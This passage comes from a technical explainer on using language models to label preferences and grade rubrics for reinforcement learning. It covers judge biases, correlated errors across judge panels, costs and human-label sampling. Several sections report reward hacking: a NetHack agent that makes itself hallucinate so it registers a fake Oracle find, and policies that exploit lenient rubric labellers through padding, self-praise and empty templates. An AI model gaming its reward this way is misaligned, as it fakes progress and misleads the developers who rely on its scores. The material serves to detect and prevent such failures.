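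Tan and colleagues found with JudgeBench that a labeller has most trouble with factual errors it would have made itself. When Norman and colleagues tested models on the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct response in 96.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6%, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5.4 and 66.7% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers in that benchmark, and a newer policy will make mistakes that are harder to spot.

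When a labeller can't check a claim, it may rely on tone. Norman and colleagues' tests covered position and length but not tone, so a developer has to measure this separately. One way is to write a correct and a wrong reply to each question, with a confident and a hesitant version of both. The results might look like this invented example:

| Tone of the two replies | Correct reply chosen |
|---|---|
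| Equally confident | 95% |
| Only the correct reply is confident | 99% |
| Only the wrong reply is confident | 70% |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, 95% corresponds to a gap of 2.9 in favour of the correct reply and 70% to a gap of 0.8, so a more confident tone shifts the gap by about 2.1. Suppose that on harder questions the labeller picks the correct reply only 60% of the time when the tone is equal, a gap of 0.4. If confidence still shifts the gap by 2.1, the labeller will choose the correct reply 16% of the time when the wrong one sounds more confident. The same bias lowers accuracy much more on these questions because the labeller's preference for the correct reply is weaker to begin with.

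The test should therefore include questions the labeller can't answer. If all the questions are easy, the bias may look harmless. The developer can find the hard ones by asking the labeller each question directly and comparing its answers with known correct ones.

Checking whether the labeller favours flattery takes two tests. The first adds a compliment, such as "What a thoughtful question!", to one of two identical replies. If the task description asks only for accuracy, the compliment shouldn't affect which reply the labeller prefers. If it asks for friendliness, the labeller may be right to prefer the reply with the compliment, so the description must specify whether compliments count before the test can reveal an error.

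The second test checks whether the labeller favours replies that agree with the user. The user asks a neutral question in one version of the prompt and adds a wrong opinion about the answer in the other. The labeller compares the same two replies each time, one correct and one that supports the wrong opinion. Suppose it chooses the correct reply 90% of the time after the neutral question and 75% of the time after the opinion. The 15-point drop measures how much it favours agreement, because the facts haven't changed.

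Giving the labeller a correct reference answer should reduce its dependence on tone, since it can check the replies against that answer. It will still have to guess about any claim the reference doesn't cover. Telling the labeller to ignore tone is simpler, but it may then favour hesitant replies, so the developer needs to repeat the test.

### When several labellers repeat one error

A developer might hope to cancel these biases by asking several models. How much the models agree depends heavily on which pairs of responses they compare. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) had GPT-4.1 rank four responses to each prompt and compared its rankings with those of two other models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.48 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5. If there were no ties, GPT-4.1 and each of the other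 models put about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order.

Gemini 3 Pro agreed with GPT-4.1 on 99.8% of selected pairs in which GPT-4.1 had ranked a response of one type first and a response of another type last. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 99.4%. A developer who checks only such extreme pairs will learn little about how the models judge responses of similar quality.

A panel corrects only the mistakes its members don't share. Suppose each labeller is right on 80% of pairs, and the majority decides. In the last column, every labeller makes the same mistake on 10% of pairs and errs independently on the rest:

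| Labellers | Majority right if all mistakes are independent | Majority right if 10% of pairs fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |

Even a thousand labellers couldn't get past 90% in the last column.

Real panels share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent labellers the panel was worth:

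effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of labellers and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is about 2.2. As k grows, it approaches 1/φ, so no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of sentences, it did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a label that differs from the human majority's is not always a clear mistake, but a similar calculation on ordinary preference pairs gave an effective number of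 2.0.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten labellers, which together gave only as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored the labellers' shared errors. A developer who ignores shared errors could likewise conclude that a policy had improved when it hadn't.

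Choosing stronger models doesn't prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 errors that a specialised judging model called Jev had made with high confidence. A panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

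Keeping only unanimous labels helps somewhat. The three labellers that Ryu and colleagues used matched known human preferences on 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of pairs. Their majority vote matched on 79.0%, which is worse than the best single labeller, and their unanimous choices matched on 83.1%. If the labellers' mistakes had been independent, unanimous choices would have matched about 98% of the time. Mistakes in the human preferences probably explain part of the gap. The filter also removed 40% of the pairs labelled for training, because the three labellers disagreed on them.

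Panels are more useful against biases that differ between models. If one labeller favours the first position and another favours the second, their biases will partly cancel out, as will those of models that each prefer their own family. But the panel has to be balanced. When Awuni and colleagues used a panel in which one labeller was from the same family as the model that wrote one of the two responses, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

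Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that labellers share. Suppose two labellers each get 40 of 200 such examples wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about eight. If they are both wrong on 24, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5, and three labellers with that correlation are equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones.

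The same examples can help the developer choose how to combine the votes. If three models from one company repeat each other's errors, the developer can count them as a single vote. If every model makes the same error, no voting rule will remove it. The developer then has to change the task description, give the labeller more information, or use human labels for those pairs.

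## Failures that appear once an agent is trained on the labels

A developer can test a labeller only on behaviour that already exists, and training then produces new behaviour on which the labeller has not been tested. Training moves the policy towards whatever the labeller scores highly, including anything it scores too highly.

### How a rare mistake becomes common

A hypothetical labeller scores a negotiating agent's messages from 0 to 1. It correctly gives ordinary messages 0.5, and its only mistake is giving 1 to a kind of empty flattery that also deserves 0.5. Before training, the agent writes such flattery in one message out of 1,000, so the labeller is 99.9% accurate. A developer who checks 200 messages has an 82% chance of seeing none of this flattery.

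Training covers far more behaviour than the check. If the policy makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts, about 16 of the 16,000 messages will contain the flattery, and each will probably be the top-scoring attempt for its prompt. Training makes such messages more likely. If every round raises the odds of flattery by half, the numbers change like this:

| Rounds of training | Messages with the flattery | Labeller's accuracy |
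|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 5% | 95% |
| 17 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 96% | 4% |

The labeller doesn't change, but its accuracy collapses because the policy now writes mostly messages that the labeller misjudges. Giving a rare, excellent message 0 instead of 1 does less harm. The policy misses a chance to improve, but it doesn't learn to write more mislabelled messages.

Klissarov and colleagues derived a related result in their 2024 comparison of four kinds of reward. They treated the reward model's score, h, as an estimate of how promising a state is, and added it to the environment's own reward, r:

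new reward = r + (1 − λ) × γ × (average h of the next state).

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value makes the policy rely more on h and less on distant rewards. The gap between the trained policy and the best possible one splits into three terms, one of which is proportional to the average of h − V over the states the current policy reaches, where V is the value of a state under the best policy for the new reward. This term grows when h overrates those states. Accurate scores for the original dataset don't reduce it once the policy visits other states, so the researchers concluded that h has to be updated on the policy's current behaviour. In their NetHack experiment without message counts, exploration failed when they collected all the preferences before training, and also when the reward ignored earlier observations.

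### The agent that hallucinated its goal

One NetHack task gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on this reward plus one learned from a language model's preferences between game messages. The agents succeeded about 30% of the time.

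When the researchers inspected the agents' behaviour, they found that the agents almost never went past the first level. An agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player in NetHack sees monsters as other characters, so the agent looked for a monster and stayed near it, without fighting back if it attacked. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster came to look like the Oracle. The environment checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

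The loophole was in the environment's reward, but agents trained on that reward alone never found it. They earned nothing until their first success, which required fighting and staying alive, and the labeller's reward taught both. The labeller also gave some of its highest scores to messages offering the agent a corpse to eat, which may have helped. Once an agent had found the loophole, it had little reason to look for the real Oracle. With the weights the researchers used, one success nominally counted as much as 5,000 messages with a score of 1.

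Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward led to the trick by itself. Checking the labeller's preferences would not have revealed the problem, since it is reasonable to prefer an agent that kills monsters and finds food.

The researchers then reworded the labeller's prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning. Agents trained with the new prompt went down through the dungeon to find the Oracle, as intended. The new wording changed the preferences slightly, which was enough for the agents to learn a different strategy even though the environment's loophole was still there. The two prompts produced no significant difference in performance on the task of maximising the game score, so a developer who compared them only on that task would have considered them interchangeable.

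To close the loophole, the researchers changed the success condition so that the agent had to stand by the Oracle without hallucinating. Agents trained on the combined reward could still solve this version, though less often. Agents trained on the labeller's reward alone did only slightly better than the other methods. The researchers suggested naming the task in the prompt, because the Oracle is in only one of the dungeon's two branches and nothing led the labeller to prefer that branch.

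On the original task, agents trained on labels from Llama 2 70B found the Oracle much more consistently than agents trained on labels from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Hallucinated Oracles count as finds in that measure, so some of the larger model's advantage may have come from labels that better prepared agents to exploit this loophole.

### Language models that satisfy only the labeller

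In the Oracle task, the labeller's judgements were sensible. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the labeller makes mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer medical and science questions. The model's reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a labeller marked as met. The labeller was GPT-4o-mini in half of the main runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, in the other half. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers throughout but had no influence on training.

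Before training, GPT-4o-mini looked usable as a labeller. On the untrained policy's answers, it matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and gave undeserved credit on 10.3%. As training went on, the three panel models unanimously rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 10.3%, which is a share of all criteria, but their rise shows that a growing part of the policy's apparent progress came from the labeller's mistakes.

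With GPT-OSS-120B as the labeller, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. Training a larger policy on GPT-4o-mini's medical labels made little difference. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. The labeller credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the specific one required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly identical for both and barely changed during training. Replacing a weak labeller with a strong one therefore left the agent fewer mistakes to exploit, but all three kinds remained.

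Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to test questions from other datasets. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of medical conversations, both models' scores rose until about step 240. Claude's score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The decline on the science test, ResearchQA, was much steeper:

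| Study and labeller | Test | Best score from an independent grader | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench | 29.3% at step 200 | 27.7% at step 450 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | HealthBench | 31.9% at step 350 | about the same at step 450 |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench-Hard | 31.2% near step 240 | about 28% at step 600 |
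| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | ResearchQA | 67.5% near step 200 | about 46% at step 600 |

By the end of the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and many late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Claude's stricter grading alone can't explain the decline. A grader that is always 10 points too harsh lowers the whole curve by 10 points but doesn't make it rise and then fall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors could have changed as the policy's style changed, but the empty templates make a real loss of quality more likely. They also credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with measuring the same rise and fall in 2023 for policies trained on learned reward models.

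### A preference planted on purpose

A labeller normally has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against a rubric. Another copy checked for a chosen feature, and the reward rose by 0.5 if it was present. The researchers tried four features (specific words, format, tone and self-praise) on two datasets, one on instruction following and one on health. The policy was a small model, Qwen3-4B.

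The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exploitation began at step 68 in the fastest case and at step 478 in the slowest. On the instruction-following dataset, the timing depended on how the feature was related to good work early in training:

| Feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of the exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
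| Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

An odds ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of finding self-praise in a successful response were about half those in an unsuccessful one. Training on successful responses therefore discouraged self-praise at first, and the policy took longer to learn to exploit the bonus. A short trial run could miss this kind of failure. The researchers suspect that, in the two settings without exploitation, the policy produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn to exploit the bonus in the time available.

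The exploitation also affected results outside the training reward. On IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, the policy scored 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training without a planted bias, and 23.7% after training with the bonus for self-praise. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two responses, the policy trained with that bonus scored slightly higher than the one trained without it (10.5 compared with 8.5). The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shared some of the planted biases, in which case its scores would not show the damage.

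None of the three studies had people rate the trained policies' answers, so the evidence for a fall in quality comes mainly from other models and automatic tests. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. On a measure that counts passes and fails equally, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The answers in this check came from older GPT-4 models, so the panel's judgements might be less reliable on answers from a policy that has learned to exploit a labeller.

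### When the labeller follows an incomplete rubric

GPT-OSS-120B applied the rubrics much more accurately than GPT-4o-mini, but a panel of three models still judged the medical policy trained on its labels to be worse overall than the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

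The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. Each extra claim is therefore another chance to meet a criterion, and a false claim usually doesn't lower the score. Over training, the share of content criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

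The judgements without rubrics weren't neutral, because the prompt asked for separate scores for conciseness and relevance and told the models to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Patients or doctors might care more about completeness. But the loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. A policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels declined about twice as much in overall quality.

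HealthBench, whose scores are in the table above, also uses rubrics, and about 76% of their weight is on things an answer should contain. The quality of the GPT-OSS-120B policy's answers could therefore have fallen in ways the test largely doesn't measure, even though its score stayed steady. Doctors wrote those rubrics, so having people write the criteria doesn't prevent this imbalance.

### Policies that label their own work

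Some developers use the same model as policy and labeller. In Lee and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, a policy improved when trained on labels from its own starting model, but the labeller stayed fixed. Updating the labeller along with the policy is riskier, because a change in the policy's style can then change the standard used to judge it.

Suppose a labeller prefers a padded reply to an equally good short one 60% of the time, and the policy initially pads 10% of its replies. Assume that each round of training multiplies the odds of padding by the labeller's odds of preferring it, which start at 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the labeller stays fixed, the policy pads 46% of its replies after five rounds. If the updated policy does the labelling instead, and its preference for padding grows to 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% in later rounds, it pads 90%. Keeping the labeller fixed slows the drift towards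 padding but doesn't stop it, because the labeller still prefers padded replies.

Whether a labeller's preferences grow like this depends on how much learning to write in a style changes a model's judgement of that style. Awuni and colleagues found a link between a labeller's preferences and predictable text, which is a reason to expect some effect, but they did not study repeated self-labelling. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) for the concern that gains on self-graded rubrics may not carry over to stronger evaluators.

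A labeller can also pass its traits to a separate policy. For example, a planted bias that rewarded self-praise produced a policy that praised itself. If that policy later labelled another policy's work, it could pass the trait on again, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. The two settings without exploitation suggest that this transfer has a limit, because a policy can't earn a bonus for behaviour it never produces.

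### Remedies and their limits

The penalty for drifting away from the original model can be too weak. With Lee and colleagues' weights, a policy that always flatters gains about 0.48 (0.95 × 0.5) and loses only about 0.35 (0.05 × ln 1,000) to the penalty. The best trade-off is to flatter 93% of the time. With weights of 0.90 and 0.10, this falls to 8%, but an equally rare behaviour that truly deserved a score of 1 would also stay at 8%, because the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. Mahmoud and colleagues used such a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and the policy still exploited the labeller. They didn't compare different coefficients, so their runs don't show whether a stronger penalty would have worked without suppressing too many good changes.

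New labels on the policy's current behaviour can keep a reward model from becoming outdated, as they did in the 2024 NetHack experiment, but they help much less when the labeller itself is wrong. In the studies by Mahmoud and Yang, the labeller judged the policy's new answers throughout training, and the policy still exploited it. New labels help with this problem only if they come from a better source or if the developer updates the task description to cover the new behaviour.

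A second labeller that never affects the reward can reveal the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for Yang and colleagues, who used it only for periodic tests because it cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The second labeller also needs to be asked a different question, because with the same rubric it can catch criteria that the first labeller wrongly marked as met, but not faults that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues found those faults only by asking for an overall judgement as well. Even then, a second labeller can make the same mistakes as the first, as the Arena-Hard result suggests.

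A computed check doesn't have a language model's biases, but it can be incomplete too. The agent got round the environment's computed test for the Oracle because the test didn't cover hallucination. Adding that condition fixed the known loophole, but the researchers only knew to add it after watching the agent. Simple measurements can show a developer when to inspect an agent's behaviour. With GPT-4o-mini as the labeller, for example, the medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length, though length alone doesn't show whether the extra text is useful.

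Early stopping keeps a version of the policy from before the decline, but the developer needs to know when the decline begins. The labeller's own scores don't show it, because they keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a signal that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers, with and without the rubric in the prompt:

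gap = (average without the rubric) − (average with the rubric).

With averages of −1.1 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to answer without the rubric much as it would with it. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the checkpoint the panel scored highest. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the checkpoint with the gap closest to zero was at most 0.13% below the panel's best score, while the checkpoint GPT-4o-mini scored highest was 0.45% to 1.81% below it.

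This signal can't detect an incomplete rubric. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued training, even though the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric. Each run used only one random seed, so the timing could differ in a repeat.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They used the same selection for every answer to a given prompt so that the scores stayed comparable. A formula that satisfies one general criterion, such as "well-organized", then earns credit only some of the time. Removing half the criteria raised Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. Removing 60% did slightly worse than removing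 none. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, and a developer could combine this with random removal.

Randomly removing rubric criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The policy trained on the full rubric had reached 67.5% near step 200, while the one trained with random removal later averaged 57.4%. Stopping at the right time would therefore have helped more on this test than removing criteria and continuing to train. Removing criteria and stopping at the right time could have kept the score at 69.8%, the peak with random removal.

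## Deciding which labels still need people

A developer who has tested a labeller can let it label everything, go back to human labels, or divide the work. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a language model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Using people only for occasional checks could therefore save money, but how much depends on how much text the labeller writes and how many of its mistakes people would have caught.

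### What a label costs

The estimate was for comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens it read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens it wrote. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the explanation 61, and the labeller judged each pair in both orders:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057.

The researchers based the human price on a Google service that charged about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one person's judgement would cost about $0.67. Labelling 92,000 pairs would cost roughly $5,300 with the model and $62,000 with people.

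Lee and colleagues left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the labeller. They also seem to have counted the prompt only once for each ordering of a pair, although they sent it again with the explanation to get the choice. If they had to pay for it both times, each pair would cost about $0.11, and human labels would be six times as expensive instead of twelve.

Labellers that reason at length can lose the advantage altogether, because developers usually pay for reasoning tokens as text the model writes. At the 2023 prices, the cost would rise like this:

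| Tokens written each time the labeller judges a pair | Cost per pair, both orders |
|---|---|
| 61 | $0.06 |
| 1,000 | $0.17 |
| 5,000 | $0.65 |

At about 5,200 tokens, the language model would cost as much as a person. Prices have changed since 2023, so a developer should run a few dozen real pairs, count the tokens and recalculate the cost. The cost of human labels varies just as much. A doctor who earns $120 an hour and needs five minutes per pair costs $10 a pair, 15 times the price in the estimate.

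### How many pairs people should check

If the labeller agrees with people on a share *a* of *n* randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n).

With 78% agreement and $0.67 per human label, this gives:

| Pairs checked | Margin of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.1 points | $67 |
| 400 | ±4.1 points | $268 |
| 1,650 | ±2.0 points | $1,106 |
| 6,600 | ±1.0 point | $4,422 |

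Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. 400 pairs are enough to reject a labeller that people agree with only 65% of the time, but not to tell whether agreement is 78% or 80%. Even 1,650 pairs are less than 2% of the 92,000 that people would otherwise have to label.

A random sample can hide a serious weakness in a rare type of case. Suppose 90% of a negotiating agent's messages go to calm customers and 10% to angry ones, and the labeller agrees with people on 82% of the messages to calm customers and 42% of those to angry ones. Overall agreement is 78%, even though the labeller does worse than a coin flip with angry customers. A random sample of 400 pairs would include only about 40 involving angry customers, giving a margin of error of about 15 points for that group. If the developer instead samples 200 pairs of each type and weights the results by how common the types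 are, that margin shrinks to about 7 points, while the overall margin grows only from 4.1 to 4.8 points.

Because training changes the policy's behaviour, people also need to check new samples from later versions. With 400 pairs in each check, the margin of error for the difference between two checks is nearly 6 points, so a fall in agreement from 78% to 74% could easily go unnoticed. Some of the later pairs should include the responses the labeller scored highest, since these will include any whose undeserved rewards are shaping the policy.

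### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Human labels can also correct the labeller's results. Suppose it marks 80% of 10,000 messages as polite. People check another 400 messages of the same kind and find 74% polite, while the labeller marks 82% of those 400 as polite. It is 8 points too generous, so the corrected figure for the 10,000 is 80% − 8%, or 72%. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected figure is right on average and gives its variance, which amounts to

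p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m.

Here p is the share of messages the labeller marks as polite, n is the number it labels, and m is the number people check. d is the share of messages on which the labeller and people disagree, and b is the labeller's average error, 0.08 in this example. If d is 0.12, the margin of error is 3.4 points, compared with 4.3 points for the 400 human labels alone.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that each extra model label makes the estimate more precise without adding bias. But model labels shrink only the first term, which is already tiny here. Shrinking the second term requires more human labels or a labeller that makes fewer mistakes.

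The gain from the correction nearly disappears at the levels of agreement common for preferences. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new policy beats the old one, and the true answer is close to 50%. If the labeller disagrees with people on 22% of pairs without favouring either policy, the correction reduces the margin of error from 4.9 points with 400 human labels alone to 4.7. If the disagreement is above 25%, this version of the correction does worse than the human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also found that a corrected estimate can beat human-only evaluation when the labeller is accurate enough, and that planning how many human labels to collect for each type of response can narrow the confidence interval further.

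Very small human samples are risky. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which the correction sometimes did worse than ordinary statistics with very few human labels, and its software requires at least 15. In about 3.7 million simulated tests where no real difference existed, the correction kept false positives at the intended rate, even when the simulated labeller had several biases at once.

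The correction applies to an average, so a developer can use it to estimate how polite a policy is overall, but not to find which labels are wrong or to fix the reward for a particular message. To improve the training labels, the developer has to decide which pairs people should see.

### What a unanimity filter discards

A developer can also keep only the labels on which several models agree, as Ryu and colleagues did with three models for grammar corrections. To test this filter, four people compared 50 pairs on which the models were unanimous and 50 on which they had split two to one:

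| Models' votes | Pairs on which at least three people agreed | Models' choice matched those people |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 31 of 50 | 24 of 31 (77.4%) |
| Split | 19 of 50 | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the gap between 77.4% and 57.9% runs from about −7 to 46 points. There is stronger evidence that people also find the split pairs harder, since the difference between 31 and 19 was statistically significant.

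The filter discarded 3,247 pairs and kept 4,846. If the small sample is typical, people had a clear preference on more than 1,200 of the discarded pairs, and the reward model could have learned from them. Training the reward model on pairs that were hard to tell apart would also have been useful, because a policy that has already improved tends to produce responses of similar quality.

Having people review only the split pairs would recover this information but miss more than half of the models' errors. The models' choice went against a clear human preference on 7 of the 50 unanimous pairs and 8 of the 50 split ones. Scaled up to the full set, that is roughly 680 errors among the unanimous pairs, which are kept, and 520 among the split pairs, which are discarded. The unanimous pairs have a lower error rate where people agree, but they contain more errors because there are more of them and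 people agree on them more often.

### Sending selected pairs to people

Simply combining human and AI labels doesn't seem to help. In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of preferences. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly.

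The AI labels seem to have covered pairs that people had already labelled. If so, an AI label that agreed with the human one added little, and one that disagreed pulled the pair towards a tie. The researchers suggested collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then having people label the improved policy's behaviour.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used human labels to replace AI labels that were probably wrong. GPT-4o labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they then calculated how much higher the reward model scored the response GPT-4o had preferred. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the other labels. A gap around or below zero suggests a mistake, and people labelled pairs from this group. The researchers reversed labels with strongly negative gaps without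 human review. They then trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

How they combined the two kinds of labels made a large difference. In one test, they gave each human label four times the weight and left out many of GPT-4o's doubtful labels. The table shows how often the reward model matched the human preferences in two test sets, one of chatbot conversations (HH-RLHF) and one of Reddit summaries:

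| Training after the first round | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (first reward model) | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Five rounds, human labels added at normal weight | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Five rounds, extra weight and doubtful labels left out | 87.7% | 83.7% |

In the main experiment, people labelled 6% of the conversation pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. The policy trained on the resulting conversation data beat its starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a policy trained entirely on human labels and 52.5% for one that used as many human labels as the first policy but on randomly chosen pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so they don't show that people would prefer the policy.

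The accuracy figures are also surprisingly high. In *RLTHF*, Xu and colleagues relabelled the whole conversation dataset, then trained a reward model that matched the human test labels 91.8% of the time. But *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) puts agreement between people on HH-RLHF at about 63%. If people's mistakes are independent, even a perfect labeller would match one person's labels only about 76% of the time. The human labels in the *RLTHF* experiment must therefore have been unusually consistent, and the method may save less work with ordinary annotators.

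This way of choosing pairs misses systematic errors. If GPT-4o always rates padded replies as better, the reward model learns to score them higher too, and the wrong labels get large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues had people check some of the best-fitting pairs, but they checked less than 0.1% of the dataset. A check that small would reveal a complete misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a narrower bias.

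*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes another signal, a range around the labeller's score that should contain the correct score about 90% of the time. A wide range suggests that a person may need to review the case. Like split votes, this signal reveals the labeller's doubt, so it can miss cases where the labeller is confident but wrong. Whichever signal the developer uses, human reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on randomly chosen pairs that seem safe.

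Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used their reward model's errors to choose which new pairs to label. They looked for pairs that the model got wrong in a trusted set labelled by people. For each one, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from an unchecked pool. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, so the method is not zero-shot. It can expose a confident mistake, but only if the trusted set contains an example of it.

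In a single-round test, labels from language models given no human examples raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human labels raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the models' prompts made the score 0.9 points higher than it was without them. The researchers acknowledge that weak labellers may explain part of the model labels' poor result.

The best choice of pairs also depends on the budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that its Swiss InfoGain method got more information from each human preference when the budget was tight, but another method produced better rankings when labels were almost unlimited. People can also give correct answers instead of preferences. These answers may cost more but carry more information. In *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), Dong, Hou and colleagues derived a method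 for dividing a fixed budget between correct answers and preferences.

### Spreading a few human labels over many pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif recorded a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it read each response in up to 500 human-labelled pairs. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones using these numbers. Fitting the probe took less than a minute on one GPU. They then used it to label about 50,000 more pairs and trained a policy on them.

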